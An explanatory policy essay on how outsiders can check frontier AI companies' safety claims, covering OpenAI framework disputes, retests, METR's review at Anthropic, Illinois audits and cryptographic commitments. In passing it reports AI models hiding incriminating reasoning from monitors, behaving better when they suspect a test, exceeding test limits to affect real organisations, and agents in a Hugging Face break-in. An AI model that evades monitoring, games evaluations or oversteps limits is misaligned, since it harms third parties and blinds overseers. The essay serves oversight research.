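Some self-reports still deserve more trust than others because the company has less to gain from them. OpenAI has an obvious interest in calling Astra better aligned. It has much less interest in reporting that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol because Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. The "Critical" rating obliges OpenAI to take extra precautions, but it also makes its product look powerful.

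Careful readers can still catch changes between documents. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, makes the alignment claim without a caveat that appears in the current card. The added caveat refers readers to the tests' limitations, including "evaluation awareness", a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it.

Mistakes inside a test are much harder for readers to find. On 22 September OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a medical test, because it had set up the earlier evaluations wrongly. HealthBench has little to do with catastrophic risk, but the public would be just as unable to see a similar error in a hacking or biology test until the company announced it.

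### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

Less than six weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating it. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as "High" risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The group argued that this rating triggered OpenAI's promise of special safeguards against misalignment, which are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The group said that OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release, and that SB 53 made the promise legally binding.

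OpenAI told Nolan that it was "confident in our compliance" with the law and that the group had misread the framework. It said it had intended to require those safeguards only when a model combines high hacking ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't demonstrated that autonomy. But the company called its framework's wording "ambiguous". Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, responded that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him.

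California's Department of Justice would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. No official finding appears to have followed.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) settled much of the dispute. It confirms that the company treated the model as High, although it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level. OpenAI was monitoring internal use of the model, but only after the fact. It wrote that this monitoring couldn't prevent harm well enough to be "adequate for a Safeguards Report" on internal deployment, the kind of document in which it justifies its safeguards. It also acknowledged that its framework "could give the impression" that any internal deployment at the High level requires safeguards. OpenAI published this clarification with the model, so the public had only the ambiguous wording until release day.

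The two sides therefore largely agreed about what OpenAI had done, but disagreed about whether the framework required autonomy as a second condition. Testing the model could not settle that question. A court would have to decide how much weight to give a company's later explanation of what it meant. If courts gave such explanations a lot of weight, companies could escape many of their promises by clarifying them afterward.

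OpenAI's reading also left open the factual question of whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test or threshold for this and relied on its experts' judgment and substitutes such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of computer tasks. The Midas Project objected that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked such autonomy, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

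The system card contains evidence for both views. Testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model produce new findings after tens of hours of analysis and at least 50 million tokens. OpenAI wrote that the model's performance in simulated attacks on computer networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". But the model failed 3 of the 15 attack scenarios, and it solved none of the challenges in a separate outside test of multi-stage attacks. Without a threshold, these results can't show whether the model had enough autonomy to need the safeguards. OpenAI's claim that it didn't was therefore too vague to be true or false, so even someone inside the company couldn't have checked it.

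OpenAI could also have argued that the Preparedness Framework was a voluntary policy and not its legal framework under SB 53, but it doesn't seem to have done so. That argument would have been difficult to make in February, because OpenAI didn't publish its separate compliance document until May. It would be easier to make about a similar lapse today.

### Watchdogs and the "Critical" threshold

The Hugging Face break-in in July led to a second dispute over the same framework. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* that several experts thought the models involved had reached the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" at that level until it had specified suitable safeguards and security standards.

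A model can reach this level by exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, or by inventing and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, thought a plain reading covered the July attack. But he pointed out that the framework refers to exploits "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws the agents had used were severe enough. OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's specific questions about the threshold but said a review was under way. In its first account of the incident, it had promised to consider the results under its Preparedness Framework.

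Outsiders had far better evidence than in February, because there was a victim and both companies had described the attack. They still couldn't settle the matter, because the threshold was open to interpretation.

According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI announced on 18 August that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the Critical threshold, and that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. It confirmed the rating in September. But a different unreleased model had taken part in the break-in, so the watchdogs can't use Astra's rating to check whether they were right about July. OpenAI also wrote that it had paused work on Astra that didn't meet its new internal safeguards until it could make that work comply. Readers of the card can't tell how much work stopped or for how long, so they can't compare the pause with the promised halt.

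The July attack revived the February argument. The agents had worked on their own for days, which seemed to meet OpenAI's extra condition for requiring safeguards, so Johnston asked where the safeguards were. OpenAI wrote in September that its framework required safeguards for internal use of Astra because the model had hacking skills and could act autonomously. This matches the reading OpenAI defended in February, but it leaves unclear whether the same safeguards were already due for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High and which took part in the attack.

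Both complaints concern OpenAI, but they don't show that OpenAI follows its framework less faithfully than its rivals follow theirs. OpenAI published named risk levels and attached specific consequences to them, so the watchdogs could compare its commitments with what it did. A company with a looser framework might behave worse and attract fewer complaints.

### Why a retest may not match the developer's result

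Outsiders can sometimes check a company's results by testing the released model. SecureBio's harder virology test, for example, showed that OpenAI's report on o3 had given a misleading impression. But an outsider who reruns a test often gets a different score even when the developer reported its own honestly.

The public version of a model may have different safeguards from the version the developer tested. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that Fable and Mythos are still one model with different safeguards, so a member of the public who measured Fable's hacking ability would partly be measuring its safeguards. For one test of covert influence campaigns in its September card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic used a "helpful-only" variant with reduced safety training that it doesn't sell.

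OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex also complicate a retest. OpenAI sends some high-risk requests to a less capable model, so a researcher who asks for help with advanced hacking may unknowingly be testing the wrong model. OpenAI also counts refusals as successes when it decides whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, because a refusal might hide real ability. GPT-5.3-Codex refused to answer, or deliberately limited its answer to, 8.3% of the questions on one biology test. An outsider who marked those questions wrong would get a score up to 8.3 percentage points lower from the same responses.

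A model can also have several versions, because developers save many snapshots during training and may update a product after release. Irregular and Apollo Research, two outside organisations that tested GPT-5.3-Codex before its release, each received what OpenAI called a "near-final, representative version". Outsiders have to trust that description. In the Astra card, OpenAI warns that its scores for older models may come from later versions of those models and may differ from the scores it published at their release.

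Anyone who retests a model needs to know which tools and effort setting were used, because these can matter as much as the model. Irregular let GPT-5.3-Codex take up to 1,000 turns on each challenge, with web search, a very high effort setting and no sandbox (a closed environment that limits what an agent can do). When the model gave up, the testers told it to continue. A researcher who used the default settings would probably get a lower score. But more effort doesn't always help. In June Anthropic corrected its card for Fable 5, which had wrongly attributed the model's best Vending-Bench result to "max" effort instead of the lower "high" setting. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* labels the model's 41.3% score on the Remote Labor Index, a test of freelance work, as a high-effort result.

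Long tests are also expensive. Anthropic charges $40 per million output tokens for Fable 5.2, so a run that generated 50 million tokens would cost $2,000, and sixteen such runs would cost $32,000. A well-funded institute can afford that, but a volunteer watchdog may not be able to.

OpenAI gave its models sixteen attempts at each simulated network attack and recorded a pass if at least one attempt worked. If a model succeeds 10% of the time and the attempts are independent, its chance of passing is 1 − 0.9^16, or about 81%. An outsider who gave the model only one attempt would usually see it fail. Both results would be correct, because the developer would be testing whether the model can ever carry out the attack, and the outsider whether it succeeds on a typical try.

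The same arithmetic applies to dangerous behaviour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers hacking tests that the UK government's AI Security Institute ran on Mythos 5. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended limits of the test and affected real people and organisations. If every run carried a 21% risk, someone who repeated the test five times would have a 31% chance of never seeing this behaviour. A customer also couldn't recreate the conditions, because the institute had switched off the safeguards used on public models and deliberately turned on internet access.

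Sometimes the test isn't available or has changed. OpenAI used 350 unpublished virology questions from SecureBio. Because of technical problems, it ran only 34 of the 40 challenges in CVE-Bench, a public test of attacks on websites. It also repaired a flaw in one of its simulated networks after releasing an earlier model. The earlier model had passed that test and GPT-5.3-Codex failed it, but the repair may explain the difference better than a loss of skill.

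A retest that gets past a safeguard proves that the safeguard can fail, but a retest that finds nothing is only weak evidence that the model is safe. The UK institute spent about ten hours testing GPT-5.3-Codex before its release and produced a jailbreak that fitted in a single message. With up to 200 tries per request, the jailbreak worked on 78% of a set of forbidden hacking requests. A customer could attempt the same kind of attack on the released model without the company's help.

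But customers who test a model themselves risk losing access to it. OpenAI monitors accounts for dangerous hacking requests and may restrict or ban those accounts, and its systems can't always distinguish a researcher from a criminal. The EU's Code of Practice forbids signatories from retaliating against certain outside evaluators who follow its rules. The state laws give no such protection to someone who tests a model without the company's permission.

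## Can outside assessors and mandatory audits establish compliance?

Most outsiders who see a company's internal records are assessors the company has invited, and in California and New York the company decides whether to invite any. From 2028, Illinois will require every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor each year.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 is the fullest public example of an outside assessor getting access inside a company. METR examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, which nobody can measure by testing a released model.

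One of METR's reviews that year consisted mostly of reading documents. Anthropic had argued in its February Risk Report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research and development. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the report's evidence didn't adequately support this. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of staff who used the model, and METR thought the sample was too small and the answer options too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as negative. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

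METR's autumn investigation went much deeper. METR had the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Claude for free. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, as Brinsa (2026) noted in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

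METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is rough, and METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 these scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the same data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

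METR also examined what Anthropic had written about the acceleration in the public and private versions of its August Risk Report. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Brinsa reports, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private version. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

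The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's voluntary policy sets a threshold at a doubling. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report, went further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She read the public evidence as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had told investors that week that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, the company said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

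None of this shows that Anthropic broke a law. The threshold is part of a policy that the company regards as voluntary, and SB 53 excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. But METR could see that the public wording was more definite than the private wording, which no outsider could have discovered from the published report.

### What METR could not publish

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's findings, and it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses this and describes which conclusions depended on the removed material. The removed material included estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic told METR that it was removing confidential information that could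 speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation at all and urged Congress to subpoena the full report.

The public therefore has METR's conclusion but can't check most of the evidence, so readers have to decide how far to trust METR. This is better than having only Anthropic's word, because METR has less to gain from a reassuring answer and had criticised two of the company's risk reports within six months.

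*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues against putting much trust in METR's assessments of Anthropic. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw under the independence rules for accountants. During the autumn assessment, one member of METR's team discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

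Gyges' other complaint, that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, is harder to answer. Halfway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving capabilities and safety work. METR hadn't yet reached a conclusion on the question and had no power to insist on the check. METR also noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

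Anthropic's terms have also varied between reviews. For a separate review of the August report's misalignment section, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but didn't, and it made no redactions. Days earlier, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) had announced "employee-like access" for a METR team, along with work by SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Six METR employees received company equipment and desks, but Anthropic kept the right to require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

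Assessors with inside access can also test whether safeguards work. Bot Mutiny reports a three-week exercise at OpenAI in which METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in the system that had monitored the company's internal agents up to 21 July. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its working systems, but METR hasn't verified this.

### When a model suspects a test

Full access to a company's test results doesn't help assessors much if the tests are misleading. An alignment evaluation puts a model in a situation where it could deceive someone or break a rule, and records what the model does. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

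A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it takes to be real, and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 96% of test runs, it will misbehave in 0.04 × 0.10 = 0.4% of them. A tester who ran the evaluation 100 times would have a 67% chance of seeing no misbehaviour, even though the model would misbehave in 10% of real cases.

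A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing that it is, and it might then act exactly as it would have anyway. Testers could compare its behavior in runs where it was suspicious and runs where it wasn't. But if it is suspicious in 96% of runs, only about 40 in every 1,000 would be free of suspicion, so they would need a very large number of runs to detect anything but a big effect.

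The problem mostly makes good results less reliable. If a model breaks a rule even though it suspects it is being watched, the result is at least as worrying as if it had suspected nothing. Tests of ability are less affected because it is hard for a model to score well by accident, although it could deliberately score badly.

This makes records of a model's ordinary work more useful to an outside assessor, because the model has less reason to think that such work is a test. Only the company holds those records. An assessor with access to the model's written reasoning can also look for signs that it suspects a test, but the model may not write its suspicions down.

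A developer can also comply without showing that its model is safe. If it promised to test each model for deception, ran the test properly and published the true result, it has kept its promise, even if the model recognised the test every time. An auditor could correctly confirm this and still leave readers with a false idea of how the model behaves.

### How the Illinois audit will work

The Illinois Act gives an outside auditor a legal right to see a developer's records, though for a narrower purpose than METR's. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit as a significant step beyond California's and New York's laws.

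The text that the Illinois General Assembly enacted requires large frontier developers to "annually retain" a third party to audit their compliance, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The Act sets no deadline for finishing the audit. Since the Illinois duty to have a framework begins on the same day as the audit duty, an auditor might reasonably wait until there is a year of conduct to examine, and the first reports may not appear until 2029.

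The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. A large accounting firm that brings in specialists could therefore qualify, as could a small research organisation that already employs them. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit but can't make the payment depend on the result.

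These independence rules disqualify auditors with obvious conflicts, such as owning shares in the developer. The Act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is less clear whether a valuable consulting contract counts as one. The Act also doesn't limit how many years in a row a developer can use the same firm, or stop a developer from hiring the people who audited it.

The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the Act. The clause doesn't mention interviews with staff or access to the models, and "materials" might not cover either, although an auditor who couldn't question anyone would struggle to judge how a company really makes decisions. The developer may also require the auditor to work on its premises, and may restrict note-taking and the copying, keeping or removal of documents.

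The auditor's report must contain:

- a description of whether the developer has "substantially complied";
- any material deviations, with an explanation of each and recommendations for improvement;
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the company has given senior staff the responsibility and power to carry out its rules;
- the names of the people involved, any conflicts of interest and the procedures for managing them;
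- the methods and the kinds of information the auditor reviewed;
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

The developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. It must keep the unredacted report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years.

State officials may see no more than the public does. The developer sends the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the Attorney General, and if they ask for access to the report, the Act grants it "with redactions". Another clause exempts unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from public records requests, so legislators evidently thought officials might obtain one, perhaps during an investigation. But the audit clause gives officials no express right to an unredacted report. The developer makes the redactions and must describe and justify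 them, but it could remove the details behind an unfavourable finding if they also revealed a trade secret or a security weakness.

### What the audit leaves out

The audit covers compliance with "this Section", meaning Section 10 of the Act. Its title refers only to the safety framework, but the section also contains the rules on release reports, internal-use summaries and misleading statements. An auditor could therefore compare a company's full assessment of its internal use with the summary it sent to the state.

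The audit doesn't cover incident reporting or the rules protecting employees, because those are in Sections 15 and 20 respectively. An auditor doesn't have to establish whether the developer reported every critical safety incident, although that duty is among the hardest for outsiders to check.

An auditor can still examine incidents indirectly, by checking whether the company followed its framework's rules for handling them. Suppose a company promised in its framework that staff would stop a test whenever an agent gained administrator rights. If staff let the test continue, as OpenAI's did after the alert in June 2026, the auditor should record a deviation. The auditor wouldn't have to decide whether the company should also have reported the event to the state.

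Oddly, Illinois demands broader audits in a federal substitute for its Act than in the Act itself. Section 17 lets developers comply with a federal law instead of the Illinois Act if the state designates that law as equivalent. To qualify, the federal law must require independent audits of companies' catastrophic risk assessments and of their "critical safety incident reporting". Legislators clearly saw the value of auditing incident reports, so the lack of that requirement in Section 10 looks more like an oversight than a decision.

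The standard of substantial compliance also leaves the auditor a lot of discretion. If a company skipped a promised safety assessment for one of the ten models it released in a year, one auditor might find substantial compliance with a material deviation, while another might decide that the missing assessment outweighs the nine completed ones. Both would have to list the lapse if they considered it material. Readers would probably learn more from the list of deviations than from the overall verdict, unless the company redacted the list.

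A vague framework is a bigger problem for auditors. An auditor checks whether the company did what it promised, so a developer that promised "appropriate" safeguards will pass easily. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, an auditor could have read OpenAI's internal drafts and established when the company first decided that its framework required safeguards only for models with long-range autonomy. OpenAI's explanation would be much more convincing if it had adopted that reading before building the model rather than the week before release. But even an auditor could not have determined whether the model had enough autonomy to require the safeguards, because there was no threshold for it.

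### What changes when the company doesn't choose its auditor

Under the Illinois Act, the developer chooses and pays its auditor. It can't pay for a particular result, but it can hire a different auditor the next year, which gives auditors who want repeat business an incentive to please it.

The best evidence on how much this matters comes from pollution control in Gujarat, India. Plants there with a high potential to pollute must submit yearly environmental audits to the regulator, and each plant traditionally chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants. The researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to a reformed system and left the others under the old one.

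Under the reform, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, and the auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technicians then repeated the auditors' measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter (dust and soot in the air), when the true figure was 59%. Many of the reported readings were just below the limit. Auditors in the reformed system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading complied. Plants in the reformed system cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the plants that had polluted most. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully, but only at plants in the reformed system, which shows that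 they already knew how to measure pollution.

The experiment tested all the changes together, so it can't show how much random assignment or central payment would achieve alone. The repeat measurements may have been essential, since an auditor with a guaranteed fee and no fear of being checked could do less work.

| | METR at Anthropic, autumn 2026 | Illinois audit | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, reformed system |
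|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the assessor | The company and METR, by agreement | The developer | The plant | Random assignment |
| Who pays | No payment; free use of Claude | The developer, regardless of the result | The plant | A central pool, at a fixed rate |
| Who rechecks the work | Nobody, formally | Nobody, formally | Nobody, routinely | Independent technicians, for a random sample |
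| Who sees the full findings | METR and the company | The auditor and the developer | The regulator receives the audit report | The regulator receives the audit report |

A technician can measure a factory's emissions and compare them with a legal limit, but nobody can measure whether a frontier AI developer's remaining risk is "acceptable". A second auditor could recheck more concrete matters, such as whether the company ran a promised test before release or whether redacted text contained what the company said it did. Assigning auditors randomly would also achieve less when there are only a few developers and perhaps a few suitable auditors, but it would still stop a developer from replacing a strict auditor with a lenient one.

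Illinois could adopt central payment fairly easily. Large frontier developers already pay a fee under the Act when they file their ownership statements, so the state could collect audit costs the same way and hire the auditors itself. The legislature would have to amend the audit clause, which requires the developer to hire the auditor.

### How much assurance an audit gives

Two auditors can reach the same conclusion even if one spends two weeks reading policies and the other spends months comparing logs with what staff say. Financial auditors deal with this by stating how much assurance they are giving, and several researchers want AI auditors to do the same.

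The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that promotes frontier AI auditing, has proposed a scale of four AI Assurance Levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026). At the first level, the auditor examines particular systems for a limited time and depends heavily on what the company provides, roughly as outside testers do today. Higher levels require more access, time and checking of the company's account. At the fourth, the auditor continuously verifies the company's conduct, using methods that should work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. Countries might need that much certainty to rely on an international treaty. The paper recommends the first level as a baseline for all frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

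METR's autumn work at Anthropic probably went beyond the first level, given how much internal data METR saw, but it fell far short of the fourth. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems. METR worked from records and interviews that Anthropic supplied, so Anthropic could have withheld information. There is no sign that it did, but METR's methods couldn't have ruled it out.

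The Illinois Act doesn't specify a level of assurance, so a brief review of documents and a long investigation could both end in a signed statement of substantial compliance. The report must describe its methodology and the kinds of information reviewed, so readers should be able to estimate how thorough the audit was, unless the company redacts that description. Requiring auditors to state a level on a common scale would make it easier to compare companies.

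Higher levels matter more for some claims than for others. An auditor needs little more than two documents and their dates to confirm that a company published a new framework within 30 days of a change. Confirming that the company reported every serious incident would require the auditor to search for events that the company might have missed or concealed. For example, Anthropic's first search overlooked a break-in, and an auditor who relied on the list of incidents the company compiled in July would have missed it too.

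### California's proposal for embedded evaluators

California may soon go further than Illinois. On 7 December 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act, which would revise and rename SB 53. Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the bill in *RTFB* as adding "embedded evaluators and actual enforcement". It would also lower the computing threshold to 10^25 operations, the figure at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk. The bill also covers emergency shutdown and a new California Frontier AI Preparedness Center.

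Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas is a co-author of the bill, and its co-sponsors include Attorney General Rob Bonta, the state's Department of Justice and the advocacy group Encode. Several researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind have welcomed the bill in a personal capacity. Mowshowitz strongly supports it but expects legislators to fix some technical problems first.

Embedded evaluators work inside a company alongside its staff. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed them in September as a way to verify companies' safety commitments, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks. Gyges objected that a bank supervisor has the authority of a government, while METR is at Anthropic only because the company allows it. A law requiring developers to host evaluators would answer part of that objection, since a developer couldn't end the arrangement when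 it became inconvenient.

An embedded evaluator could also see problems earlier than a yearly auditor. When OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert in June 2026, an independent evaluator on site could have asked why the test was still running, while an auditor reading the records the following spring could only have described the mistake. But people who work beside a company's staff every day may come to share their assumptions, and the company may try to recruit them. A yearly auditor might be more willing to write an unwelcome report, so a state could sensibly require both.

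The Gujarat results suggest which details of AB 1 deserve the most attention as the bill moves through the Legislature. If a developer could pick and pay its own evaluators, the evaluators would have some of the same incentives as the auditors who reported readings just below the limit. If the developer could also redact what the evaluators told the state, officials would be in much the same position as readers of METR's November assessment.

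A second bill, SB 27 by Senator Josh Becker, would limit the share of a developer's computing power that can go to AI research and development, and set minimum spending on safety and security. Evaluators would have a new task, checking how companies divide their computing power. METR planned a check of this kind at Anthropic, but the company called it off.

### Are there enough auditors, and is it safe to let them in?

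Few people outside the leading companies know enough about frontier models to audit them, and those who do are often the people the companies want to hire. Illinois set a late start date for audits partly for this reason. When the legislature passed the bill, MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* noted that the audit date left roughly a year and a half to build the necessary expertise. A legal requirement also creates paying customers, which should attract firms that would not have entered the field for occasional voluntary work.

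Audits wouldn't need an enormous staff. METR's assessment took about 2.5 people 11 weeks, or 27.5 person-weeks. Repeating it at five companies would take around 140 person-weeks, less than three years of one person's work. But METR investigated only one question, and a full compliance audit would cover ten framework topics, every release report and every internal-use summary. Even if that took ten times as long, about 26 full-time auditors could cover five companies each year. Finding 26 people with the right skills and no ties to the companies would be difficult but doesn't seem impossible.

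At a rough estimate of five person-years per company, an audit would be a minor expense for a business with more than $500 million in revenue, and smaller developers don't need one. The time senior engineers spend answering questions could cost more than the audit itself. A developer might also write a vaguer framework to make the audit easier to pass, which would leave the public less informed.

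There are no settled standards for auditing AI safety. Illinois requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards", but those standards come from financial accounting and don't cover how to judge a biology test or a jailbreak defence. Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, has argued that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, EconoTimes reported. Much of a compliance audit, though, doesn't require an agreed theory of AI safety, because the auditor is checking whether records show that staff kept the promises in the company's framework. Accountants already do similar work when they examine a company's internal controls. The lack of standards matters much more when auditors have to decide whether a safeguard was good enough.

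Security is the objection companies press hardest. An auditor who sees unreleased models, training methods and unfixed weaknesses becomes another target for theft. METR (2026) has disclosed two security incidents. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that let them run public AI models at METR's expense. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information either time, but it considered both incidents near misses and increased its spending on security.

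Companies can reduce this risk by keeping the information on their own premises and equipment, as Anthropic does with METR's team and as Illinois expressly allows. But if an auditor can't keep copies or notes, nobody can later recheck the work, and rechecking was part of why the Gujarat reform succeeded. A state could require the developer to store the auditor's working papers in a secure room, where a second auditor or an official could inspect them. The European Commission's evaluators can already have a company turn off its logging of their tests, so a regulator can protect its own work without taking the model off the company's premises.

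Security rules won't help if employees are afraid to speak to the auditor. One of the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October says the company objected to how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI disputes this. The Illinois Act's list of people to whom a covered employee may safely report doesn't include the auditor, though the wider clause in the state's Whistleblower Act might protect employees who do so. If it doesn't, an engineer who told the auditor about a missing test result would be safer also reporting it to the Attorney General.

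## Could technical proofs confirm a company's claims without exposing its secrets?

Techniques from cryptography and chip security could reduce the security risk of audits, because they let a company prove a specific statement about its model while keeping most of its secrets. They suit narrow factual claims, such as which model produced a reply. Most of these techniques aren't ready for the largest models, and the state laws don't require companies to use any of them.

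*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin et al., 2026) describes an insurance company that uses a model to decide claims. An auditor wants to know whether the model is accurate, and customers want to know that the company still uses the model the auditor approved. The company doesn't want to show the model to anyone. A frontier developer is in much the same position, except that some of its secrets could help someone make a weapon.

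### Committing to a test plan

A cryptographic commitment fixes the content of a document without revealing it. It usually relies on a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a 64-character fingerprint. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same fingerprint.

Suppose a developer is about to test a new model's virology skills:

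1. It writes a test plan that names the questions, allows eight attempts at each and sets 50% as the score that would trigger extra safeguards. It adds a long random number, so that nobody can discover the plan by hashing likely guesses.
2. It hashes the plan and the file of model weights, and publishes both fingerprints.
3. It runs the test and publishes its release report.
4. Months later, it shows the plan to a regulator and lets the regulator hash the weights on the company's own machines.

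If the fingerprints match, the developer has changed neither the plan nor the weights. For example, a developer whose model scored 54% couldn't pretend that its threshold had always been 60%.

A hash shows that a document hasn't changed since it was hashed, but it doesn't show when it was hashed. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) notes this limit in its own sealed research plans. To prove the date, the developer should send the hashes to the regulator, or to a public register that the developer doesn't control, before testing begins. *Evaluation Cards* includes a similar check for whether the developers of a test published a verifiable, timestamped plan before building it.

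Matching fingerprints don't prove that the plan was good. The developer could have set the threshold at 95%, or chosen questions that have little to do with making a weapon. Matching fingerprints also don't prove that the developer ran the test as planned, ran it on those weights, or ran no other tests. A developer could commit to ten plans, run all ten and show the regulator only the one with the most reassuring result. A numbered register would expose this, because nine fingerprints would remain unexplained, but it wouldn't expose tests run without a registered plan.

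A regulator should also choose the test questions only after the developer has committed to its model's weights. Luck and colleagues showed that a company that knows the test data in advance can design its training data so that the model passes the test but behaves badly elsewhere. In one experiment, a model scored over 99% on the audit data and under 30% on fresh data of the same kind. Six of the nine published certification schemes they examined were at least partly vulnerable.

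Commitments take little computation and are already in use. In April 2026, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues published hashes of documents describing security flaws that Anthropic's model had found but software makers hadn't yet fixed (*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*). They promised to release the documents within 135 days of reporting each flaw. Outsiders can then confirm that Anthropic had those documents in April.

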